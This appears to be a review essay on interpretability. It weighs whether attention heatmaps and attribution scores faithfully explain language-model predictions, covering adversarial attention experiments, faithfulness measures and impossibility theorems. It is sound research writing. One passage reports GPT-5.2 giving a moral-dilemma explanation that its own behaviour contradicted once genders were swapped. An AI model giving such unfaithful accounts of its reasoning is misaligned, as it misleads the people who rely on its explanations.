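*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness with respect to a particular model, set of input changes and margin of error. Importance scores are faithful if they predict the effects of those changes within that margin, and if the model was trained on inputs altered in the same ways. A heatmap that meets this standard gives readers precise information, such as what happens when someone blanks out a word. However, most existing classifiers were not trained this way, so the definition is more useful for building new models than for judging old ones.

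### Transformers and large language models

In transformers, raw attention is still an unreliable guide to the important tokens, as it was in the 2019 results, but gradients no longer do consistently better.

Some recent results resemble those of 2019. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, Shapley-type methods scored best on transformer text classifiers, gradient-based methods came next, and methods that used attention alone were notably weaker.

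Basu and Chakraborty got contrary results in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged attention over all layers and heads and compared it with a gradient ranking on four tasks. When they tested the rankings by deleting tokens, attention had the higher win rate in 25 of the 28 model-task pairs. On short film-review sentences, it won in all seven models.

The gradient was sometimes a weak baseline, so attention could beat it without doing well. On those short sentences, attention's win rates against random selections ranged from 45 to 68 per cent, so in some models it was no better than chance. Across both methods and all the tasks, 18 of 56 rankings did worse than random ones with deletion, and 14 of those came from the gradient. The gradient often ranked words such as "a" at the start of a sentence highest. The two methods performed more similarly on full IMDB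 reviews, where both did well in the more capable models.

Huang and Chan tested whether the highlighted tokens preserve a prediction, and found little difference between attention and gradients. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and took attention from the last layer. Averaged over five data sets, the results for attention, gradient × input and integrated gradients differed by no more than about 0.01 for each model. All three beat random scores by 0.07 to 0.10.

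When Huang and Chan instead removed the highlighted tokens, attention did about as well as random scores on both models. Gradient × input clearly beat attention on one model and fell slightly behind it on the other. Their own method had the best average results. It multiplies information from gradients and attention, much as Serrano and Smith's best ranking did.

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, tested importance maps differently, by extracting them from a trained translation model and feeding them into new models as a guide. Attention maps raised the French-to-English score from 28.79 to 40.00 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while gradient maps raised it only to 30.02. But the researchers computed the maps from the source text and its reference translation together, and supplied them during testing as well as training, so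 the maps could have leaked information about the correct answer. Also, a map that helps a new model does not necessarily describe how the old one worked.

Attention patterns are also fairly consistent between models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares 16 language models on 100 documents. The correlation between one model's attention to the tokens and the consensus of the other models was 0.86. The correlations were lower for three estimates of each token's influence, between 0.66 and 0.78. Consistent attention is useful for producing a stable heatmap, but it is not evidence of faithfulness, because different models could all attend to the same punctuation marks for reasons that have little to do with a particular prediction.

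A more direct test requires cases where researchers already know what the model used. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) created such cases by giving models passages that contradict what they learned in training. One passage claims that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. If a model that would otherwise answer "Newport" now answers "Ankara", it must have taken the answer from the passage, so a good heatmap should highlight "Ankara".

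They tested five models of up to 7 billion parameters and scored each method by 1 divided by the rank of the answer word, so 1 means first place and 0.1 means tenth. When the model had two passages to choose from, integrated gradients averaged 0.436, while attention weights from one influential head in the last layer averaged 0.162. The results on this task support the 2019 preference for saliency methods.

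Sun and colleagues tested whether importance scores reveal if a model relied on the passage it was given or on its memory. Integrated gradients and attention were both nearly useless, leaving about 91 per cent of the uncertainty in place. Replacing tokens one at a time removed about 20 per cent of it, but the results varied widely across models and data sets. When the model had two long passages, token replacement and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, and attention the earlier one, whichever the model had used.

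The best method overall in their study also displays attention weights. It searches every layer for the head that does most to favour the model's answer over the alternative, then shows where that head attends. With two passages, it averaged 0.526 for locating the answer word, ahead of integrated gradients. The search requires both candidate answers in advance, which a developer may not have for an ordinary prediction. The method also measures each head's contribution to the output before using its attention weights, so the method's success does not justify heatmaps drawn from whichever weights are easiest to extract.

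## Whether an explanation must be the only one that fits the prediction

Jain and Wallace also argue against attention as an explanation without comparing it with other importance scores. They reason that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. If the prediction stays the same, a heatmap of the new weights explains it as well as the original does, and showing people only the original is misleading. They assume *exclusivity*, meaning that no very different explanation may fit the same prediction equally well.

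Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative film review in which the classifier's own attention weights highlight "waste". With another set of attention weights that highlights "was", the output is still 0.01. They argue that "both waste and was cannot simultaneously be responsible".

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace ran two experiments that replace a trained classifier's attention weights and leave the rest of it unchanged, including the hidden states. In the permutation test, they shuffled a text's weights among its tokens 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. When there are two labels, the change in the output is the change in the probability of either label. For the "waste" review, the median change was 0.006.

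The second experiment is a search for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but barely move the output. Jain and Wallace measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no token has weight in both. For a single alternative set α̃, the search is:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |f(x, α̃) − f(x, α)| ≤ 0.01

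Here α is the original set of weights and f(x, α) is the output for text x with those weights. The allowed change in output is 0.05 for question answering, which has many possible answers. The method also searches for several alternative sets of weights at once that differ from each other.

These experiments give very different results for the two versions of the invented "what a waste" model, although both have the same heatmap and the same output.

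| | Signal only at "waste" | Signal in all three states |
|---|---|---|
| States' own numbers | 0, 0, −5.5 | −4.5, −4.5, −4.6 |
| Median change after shuffling | 0.34 | less than 0.001 |
| Least weight "waste" can have if the output moves by at most 0.01 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Largest JSD the search can find | 0.09 | 0.61 |

If the signal is only at "waste", every acceptable alternative still highlights "waste". If the signal is everywhere, almost any weights will do.

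Most of Jain and Wallace's LSTM results resemble the right-hand column. Shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the prediction, even when one token had a large weight, and for many texts the search found weights whose JSD from the originals was close to the maximum. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when attention was concentrated on a few tokens.

The main exception was the Diabetes data set, where the classifier reads a patient's discharge summary and predicts whether it carries the code for diabetes. When the classifier predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few tokens in these summaries indicate diabetes very reliably, so the prediction changes sharply when the model stops attending to them. Summaries without diabetes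 have no comparable tokens, and for those the search easily found different weights that gave the same prediction.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge two weaknesses in their argument. The trained attention mechanism might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and a prediction might have several good explanations. If there are several, they would want the model to highlight all of them, but they accept that someone else might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

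### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation results convincing and direct their reply at the adversarial weights. They first object that attention weights are computed by a component trained together with the rest of the model, so a researcher cannot change them independently. Jain and Wallace disconnected that component and chose new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any single model would produce all those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore do not accept the adversarial weights as equally good explanations.

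The other objection is that people use attention scores as one possible explanation of a prediction, not the only one. Finding alternative weights is unsurprising, because an average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the model reduces them to a single number. The search can adjust all 179 weights as long as they add up to 1 and the output stays near its old value.

In question answering, fewer sets of attention weights produce the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that shuffling the weights disturbed the answers to questions about CNN news articles. In Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the adversarial weights picked another occurrence of the right word. In one passage, both John and Sandra go to the garden, so a model asked where Sandra is could read the answer from either "garden".

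Wiegreffe and Pinter also complain that Jain and Wallace gave no baseline for how much attention weights normally vary between models. Two ordinary models trained on the same data might already have quite different weights.

### Four tests of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter designed four tests using Jain and Wallace's LSTM classifier and six of their two-label data sets. The table gives F1 scores for the four data sets they used throughout.

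| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM with uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model with uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model that learns its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model with the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
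| Simple model with adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Adversarial LSTM that supplied those weights | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an LSTM that had to give every token the same attention weight. On two sets of news texts, it did almost as well as the normal model (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). They dropped both sets, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The film-review sentences were a borderline case.

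This is a sensible way to choose data sets, but it measures how much attention improves accuracy. A model that could have done well without attention may still rely on it after training. The gap is small even for IMDB, at 0.023, so the classifier can get most of what it needs there without selecting particular words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds, which determine the random numbers training starts from, and compared their attention weights. The weights were surprisingly stable on film-review sentences but varied a lot on discharge summaries for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found on those summaries less impressive.

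This result also counts against the heatmaps. If retraining the model with another seed produces a very different heatmap for the same summary, a doctor who sees only one of them has little reason to favor the words it highlights over those the other highlights.

The third test measures whether the weights are useful outside the LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network, much like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, with fixed attention weights. On all four data sets, the LSTM's weights worked better than weights the simple network learned for itself, which worked better than uniform weights. The LSTM's attention must therefore contain information about which words matter for the task.

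**A trained adversary.** To meet their own first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original LSTM's predictions while attending to different tokens. The training minimises

|ŷₐ − ŷ_b| − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversarial model, b is the original, and ŷ is the predicted probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are. A larger λ puts more value on different attention and less on matching the predictions.

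On each data set, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversarial model whose attention differed from the original's by an average JSD of more than 0.4 and whose F1 score was within 0.01 of the original's. The two models' outputs differed by 0.014 to 0.036 on average. The researchers could increase the JSD almost freely on film-review sentences, but this was harder on Diabetes, where raising the JSD to 0.65 reduced the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690.

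Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is often easy to manipulate, but that Jain and Wallace's method made it look much easier than it is. Jain and Wallace's search put all the attention on one arbitrary token in a positive review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary gave several tokens attention weights above 0.1.

The exaggeration is smaller than it looks when the two models' attention distributions differ moderately. On IMDB, a second model was trained only to imitate the original, with no reward for different attention, and its outputs still differed from the original's by 0.011 on average. Raising the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the attention distributions from 0.04 to 0.41 increased this error only to 0.014, so most of it comes from training a second model. The error rose clearly only near the maximum JSD,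 where it reached 0.038.

When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the adversaries' weights to the simple network, its performance usually dropped sharply. On Diabetes, its score fell from 0.753 with the original weights to 0.503. On the two film-review data sets, adversarial weights were even worse than uniform ones. Anaemia was the exception, with a score of 0.932 using the adversarial weights and 0.931 using the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter explain that a few words are decisive in many of those summaries, so the adversary could not move as far from the original weights and its weights remained more useful.

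### What the two sets of results establish

Jain and Wallace's experiments examine the step where the classifier uses attention to combine its hidden states. For most texts, it could combine the same hidden states in many ways and reach the same output. For those texts, as Jain and Wallace themselves conclude, we can't say that the model predicted "negative" because it attended to "waste" rather than to something else.

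But the experiments don't show that the *word* "waste" was unimportant. In the version of "what a waste" where all three states carry the signal, the LSTM may have copied it entirely from "waste". Attention to the state at "a" would then be another way of reading the same word. Jain and Wallace treat the two states as if they were the two words when they say that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible. They warn against this mistake elsewhere.

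*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) argues that when different attention weights can give the same output, a prediction cannot be explained by saying that it would have differed had the attention been different. It adds that this threatens the faithfulness of any explanation based on attention, though such an explanation may still be plausible. *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, by Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, goes further, drawing on the philosophy of science to assert that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations at all.

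Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests establish that ordinary training tends to produce attention weights that carry information about words. They also confirm a stronger form of the original worry, because there are whole models that predict about equally well while attending to different words. As the last two rows of the table show, the adversarial LSTM for IMDB scored 0.905, slightly above the original, but its attention weights lowered the simple network's score to 0.700. A classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that its heatmap highlights useful words.

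The guiding test also does not establish whether the original heatmap is faithful, because weights that help another model may not identify the words this LSTM used for this review.

In a 2020 summary of their work, written for the AI research website AIhub, Wiegreffe and Pinter caution against a one-size-fits-all view and encourage researchers to run the tests on their own task and model.

### Exclusivity and the meaning of "explanation"

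The two groups' experiments conflict less than their papers' titles do. The groups still disagree about whether an explanation must be the only one that fits the prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this depends on the explanation's purpose.

If an explanation only has to be plausible, it matters little whether other explanations also fit. A person can give two sensible reasons for disliking a film, and the second does not make the first false or meaningless. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that Jain and Wallace's argument is invalid under this definition. To test plausibility, researchers would have to ask people whether the heatmaps convince them, and neither group did this.

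Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement if an explanation has to show how the model uses its inputs to reach a prediction. A model that can produce several very different sets of attention weights for the same prediction has a link between input and output that attention doesn't reveal. They trained adversaries for this reason, and they say the results should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide one true account.

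A faithful explanation does not always have to be the only one that fits the prediction. In the invented review where either "awful" or "waste" is enough for a negative label, it is true that "awful" was sufficient, and equally true that "waste" was. It is false that the model needed "awful", because "waste" alone would have produced the same label. Alternative explanations therefore undermine the original when it says or implies that nothing else would have been enough. Many readers infer this from a heatmap with one bright word.

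### Faithful and plausible explanations need different tests

Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers do harm when they confuse faithfulness with plausibility, and they complain that most papers do not specify which one they are evaluating. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users judge whether the model is right, even though they do not reflect its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the model's accuracy, however small, will help users in this way.

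The same system shows that several different explanations of one prediction can all be plausible. Because it chooses content words at random, it could produce a different heatmap each time someone ran it on the same correct prediction. A user might find every heatmap convincing even though all of them would misdescribe the model, and surveying users would not reveal the error.

Measurements also suggest that the two properties are separate. Basu and Chakraborty compared their win rates against random tokens with how closely the highlighted tokens matched those people had marked as reasons. In three language models that judged pairs of sentences, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak relationship but not a strong one. Scoring explanations against human highlights is therefore a poor substitute for testing faithfulness.

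### The model assumption and the prediction assumption

Nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" directly, so researchers need indirect tests of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on unstated assumptions, two of which underlie the attention dispute.

| Assumption | Statement | How researchers use it to reject a method |
|---|---|---|
| Model assumption | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. | The method gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. |
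| Prediction assumption | On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. | The method gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. |

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Jain and Wallace's search relies on the prediction assumption, since it produces different explanations for the same decision on the same text. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary relies more on the model assumption. The adversary makes nearly the same decisions as the original LSTM but has a different heatmap, so under this assumption, attention is unfaithful.

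Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without defending them, and both can fail. Suppose two programs call a review negative if it contains "awful" or "waste". The first checks for "awful" first, the second checks for "waste" first, and each stops when it finds a match. They give every review the same label. But if a review contains both words, a faithful account of the first program is that it stopped at "awful", and of the second that it stopped at "waste". The model assumption would rule out these accounts because they differ between two programs with identical outputs.

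The prediction assumption has a similar problem. Suppose a classifier has a rule for the word "awful" and otherwise uses the star rating in the text. If someone changes "awful" to "dreadful" in a one-star review, the input and the label hardly change, but the classifier switches from using the word to using the rating, so a good explanation should change too.

The trained adversaries are therefore weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than they seem. An adversarial LSTM might have a different heatmap because it works differently from the original model. To show that the original heatmap was wrong, researchers would have to show that the two models work in the same way, which the model assumption takes for granted.

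### Exclusivity beyond attention

Using a method other than attention does not ensure that only one explanation fits the prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many failures of interpretability research share a common cause, non-identifiability, which means that several distinct explanations can account equally well for the same inputs and outputs. Small choices of method determine which one a researcher finds. Explanations that agree on the observed data may also disagree on new data.

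Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to avoid this by looking inside a network for the algorithm it carries out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether that makes the explanation unique. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every *circuit*, meaning every part that could compute XOR on its own.

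Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations in all. Most of these were incompatible with one another, because they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. When the researchers repeated the exercise with other networks, none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem.

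These networks are far smaller than language models, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the results may not carry over. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to dismiss a completely different algorithm.

Their discussion of uniqueness resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's. If researchers want to predict or control a network, several incompatible explanations may serve equally well. Physicists, for example, work with two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If researchers want to know what the network actually does, they need stricter criteria than the current ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the same finding and examines its practical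 consequences when a company files an explanation with a regulator. It varies seven defensible choices of analysis and finds that circuit-based evidence does not hold up across them.

### Grading faithfulness

Counterexamples are easy to find for any method, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider the search for them unproductive. Explanations simplify, so different reasoning processes must sometimes share the same explanation, which cannot describe all of them exactly. They call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose that researchers measure the extent and likelihood of faithfulness to determine when a method is faithful enough to use.

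They suggest grading a method's faithfulness for each model and task, since it might be reliable for film reviews and unreliable for answering questions, or for particular groups of inputs, down to a single text. The attention experiments already contain differences of both kinds, which a verdict of "not faithful" would hide. Attention was harder to manipulate on the Diabetes dataset than on film-review sentences, and within Diabetes it was harder to manipulate on the summaries that the model labelled positive.

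Jacovi and Goldberg left the measures to others. Much of the later work concerns explanations that language models write about their own answers, which raise the same issue as heatmaps. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates how much each concept in a question affects a model's answers and how often the model's explanations imply that it does. The closer these match, the higher the score. The paper calculates a score for each question and averages the scores over a data set. The individual scores and the average correspond closely to the two kinds of grading that Jacovi and Goldberg suggested.

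Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, grade an explanation by how much it helps an observer predict the model. The observer, another language model, sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts its answer to a slightly different question. For example, the second question might describe a heart patient who differs only in age. The observer makes one prediction with the explanation and one without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

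NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the increase in accuracy that explanations produce, divided by the largest increase possible. If explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, with five models as observers. The scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

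Between about 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations did much worse than the average and led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

NSG measures how faithful an explanation is to a model's behaviour, so it does not require the explanation to be the only one that fits. The explanation "negative if the review contains 'awful' or 'waste'" would get a perfect score for both of the programs described above, although it leaves out the order in which each one checks the words. Such an explanation is enough for predicting a model's answers but not for repairing its code.

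Some researchers still define faithfulness as all or nothing. *SIFT* (2026) treats a language model's written reasoning as either causing its answer or not, and grades only how likely it is to be the cause. This covers half of Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal.

### What a grade measures

A graded faithfulness score can mislead as easily as a yes-or-no verdict, and a high one means little without a random baseline. One common measure, *comprehensiveness*, is how far the model's score falls when researchers delete the highlighted material. Basu and Chakraborty applied it to the written reasoning steps of ten language models and compared the results with those for randomly chosen material. Judging by comprehensiveness alone gave a different answer from judging against the random baseline in 44 per cent of 120 comparisons. In nearly all of these, the explanation looked faithful by comprehensiveness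 but had no clear advantage over a random one.

A faithfulness measure can also rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two language models on questions containing hints that changed their answers. Qwen3-8B was more faithful by an outside criterion, whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Several measures gave the same ranking, but one based on removing the reasoning ranked the other model higher, and the difference was statistically significant. Sun therefore calls validating faithfulness measures an open problem.

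Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, found that the score used to grade these autoencoders measures something other than faithfulness. A natural language autoencoder uses one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in English and another to rebuild the state from the description. The score is how closely the rebuilt state matches the original. Suppose a description says that the state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the state. If someone replaced the second part with a false purpose, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt state. Very different explanations, including false ones, can therefore all score well.

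Šekrst and Geld adopt Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. They propose scoring an explanation in proportion to the correct predictions it makes about what happens when researchers alter the state. A false purpose would then lower the score whenever it led to a wrong prediction.

Even sound measures can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three existing measures, including comprehensiveness and *sufficiency*, which is how much of the score is lost when only the highlighted words remain. In an invented example of how this happens, a model adds 0.8 to a review's negative score if the review contains "awful", "waste" or both, and 0.2 if it contains "slow". A review with all three words scores 1.

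| Highlighted word | Loss when only this word remains (lower is better) | Loss when this word is deleted (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.2 | 0 |
| "slow" | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Sufficiency ranks "awful" higher because that word supports most of the prediction. Comprehensiveness ranks "slow" higher because no other word can replace its small contribution, whereas "waste" can replace "awful". Neither measure is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness means accuracy about the model, and that accuracy is undefined until someone says what the explanation claims. Highlighting a word can mean that the prediction depends on it or that the word is enough to support the prediction. The choice between measures should depend on how people will use the explanation.

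Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must give the principal reasons for the decision, and the official interpretation of the rules forbids a lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If there were two such reasons, the lender must disclose both, even if either would have been enough alone. This requirement matches Jain and Wallace's view that a model should highlight all the reasons, not just one.

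## Whether a list of important tokens can say why a model decided

Token scores don't explain how the important tokens combined to produce a decision, even when a researcher has chosen a suitable measure and computed it correctly. Similarly, a lender can name every principal reason for refusing credit without explaining how those reasons combined. Bastings and Filippova concede that token scores are explanations "only in a very narrow sense" and doubt that anyone can fully understand a deep network's prediction by looking only at the input tokens.

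The scores would be enough if every token contributed independently. Jacovi and Goldberg's *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that each part's contribution doesn't depend on the rest. If this holds, the model's output is a sum with one number per token, and those numbers are enough to work out the output for any selection of the tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that heatmaps can be faithful in some circumstances under this assumption, but add that it has been justifiably criticized. The phrase "not good" violates it, because "not" reverses the effect of "good".

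### Two models with the same scores

Suppose two invented sentiment models give these outputs, where positive numbers mean a favourable review.

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| good | 1 | 0 |
| not | 0 | −1 |
| not good | −1 | −1 |

Model A counts "good" as praise and reverses it after "not". Model B ignores "good" and lowers the score of any text containing "not", so it would also score a review that calls a film "not bad" as negative. A developer would want to know which model they had built.

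Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the gains from cooperation among the players. To apply them to a text, a researcher starts with no tokens, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the model's output. A token's Shapley value is the average change it causes across all possible orders of adding the tokens.

| Order | A: "not" | A: "good" | B: "not" | B: "good" |
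|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "good" first | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The two models get identical scores for "not good", and so identical heatmaps, although their outputs differ for "good" on its own. In Model B, the 0 for "good" means the word never has any effect. In Model A, the 0 is the average of a positive and a negative effect that cancel out.

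Leave-one-out deletion does distinguish the models. It gives "not" −2 and "good" −1 in Model A, but −1 and 0 in Model B. However, Model A's scores add up to −3, but the whole phrase changed the output by only −1, so the scores can't be shares of that change.

Deletion also loses information about longer texts. A 50-token review has 2⁵⁰ possible selections of tokens, about a million billion, and leave-one-out uses the model's outputs on only 51 of them. Shapley values use the outputs on every selection but reduce them to 50 numbers. Both measures are weighted sums of the model's outputs, and any such measure gives the same 50 scores to many different models. Which differences between models are lost depends on the measure.

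### What attribution scores can and cannot reveal

A developer may only want to know what would happen if one feature changed a little, without reconstructing the whole model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some of the most popular scores cannot reliably answer even this. Their examples of such questions include whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some figure to improve the chance of approval, and whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark.

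Their main theorem covers every scoring method with two properties. A method is *complete* if the scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is *linear* if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of single features, it gives each feature the same score as it would for that feature's function alone. This property does not require the model itself to be linear. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, have both properties.

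The theorem also needs two assumptions about the model and its inputs:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the person is asking about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

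Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let p be the chance of a correct answer that they can guarantee for every model whose output rises, and q the same for every model whose output falls. By the theorem, p + q ≤ 1. Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 for each.

Two invented models with a single feature, x, show why. The feature's current value is 1 and its baseline is 0. The first model outputs x. The second outputs 3x until x reaches 0.5, and 2 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so completeness forces a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in the feature raises the first output and lowers the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, because its behaviour further from the input can make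 up the difference.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tabular data and three of images. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both at choosing which direction to change a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

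Some cases escape the theorem. In a linear model, the usual scores correctly describe what each feature does. The gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, and it isn't a complete method, so the theorem does not apply to it. A person can also skip the scores and query the model repeatedly. If its slope never exceeds L, and the question is whether a change in the feature of up to δ can move the output by ε, then n random queries will detect such sensitivity with a probability of at least

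1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92 per cent, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would take roughly 20,000.

The theorem does not directly cover deleting words, because a token has only two states, present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few possible values, which still excludes this case. But "not good" has a similar problem. The Shapley value of "good" is 0 in both models, yet deleting the word changes nothing in Model B and moves Model A's output from −1 to 0. The same problem makes an inference unsafe in a study of cancer trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite. Its researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility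 rule had no effect on the estimated benefit of a treatment.

*The Attribution Impossibility* establishes a separate limit, which concerns whether a ranking of correlated features stays the same across comparable models. A computer proof checker has verified the four-line core proof. Bilodeau and colleagues instead ask what can be learned about one model from a score.

### Can attention weights be causes?

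The philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which Grimsley and colleagues applied to the attention dispute in 2020, also relies on what-if questions. For Woodward, an explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if the supposed cause had been different. Researchers find this out by intervening on the cause, and the intervention must be *surgical*. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, isolating the direct effect requires changing A while holding B fixed.

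Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can intervene surgically on attention, which would mean changing the attention weights while controlling all other relevant variables. The attention step is one part of a larger system and takes its input from the earlier layers. Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, changed the weights but did not control all the other variables, so their interventions were not surgical. If surgical intervention is impossible, so is a causal explanation, and attention fails to be an explanation "by definition". Bastings and Filippova report that this conclusion follows if explanations have to be causal.

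Grimsley and colleagues call the apparently causal stories that people draw from attention "causal fake news" and recommend non-causal explanations instead. For example, a graph of the bridges of Königsberg can explain mathematically why nobody could cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk.

The premise about interventions is doubtful. In the LSTM classifier, the hidden states do not depend on the attention weights, because the model computes the states first. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights and left every state as it was, so any change in the output came from the weights. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that process images and text, gives the usual rule that setting a variable cuts the arrows that lead into it and preserves the equations that follow it. Replacing the attention weights fits this rule. One weight can't change alone, because the weights must add up to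 1, but a researcher can treat the whole set as one variable.

Grimsley and colleagues also require too much to stay fixed. An intervention has to let the steps between cause and effect change. In one of their diagrams, D affects H only through other variables, and they conclude that surgical intervention cannot explain the link because holding those variables fixed would block the effect. By that standard, pressing a switch could not explain why a lamp came on, since the current in the wire would have to stay the same.

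Later experiments have manipulated attention in this way. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Changing how a model distributed its attention across the image, while keeping the total constant, changed its answers. Even an ideal distribution recovered only 49 to 60 per cent of the correct answers that had depended on an extra reasoning stage, so attention was a cause but not the only one.

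*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) separates the attention weights from the vectors they multiply. In its test model, positions where the attention step should add almost nothing gave 99.29 per cent of their attention to the first token, whose vector was close to zero. When the researchers kept all the weights but replaced that vector with an ordinary one, the output changed a lot. A heatmap of the weights for such a position would strongly highlight the first token, although the model adds almost nothing by attending to it.

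These experiments answer only part of the causal objection, because they change the model's weights, while a heatmap scores the words in the input. Deleting a word does change the input, so a deletion score measures a causal effect, but only the effect of having that word in the text rather than leaving it out.

### When a partial account is enough

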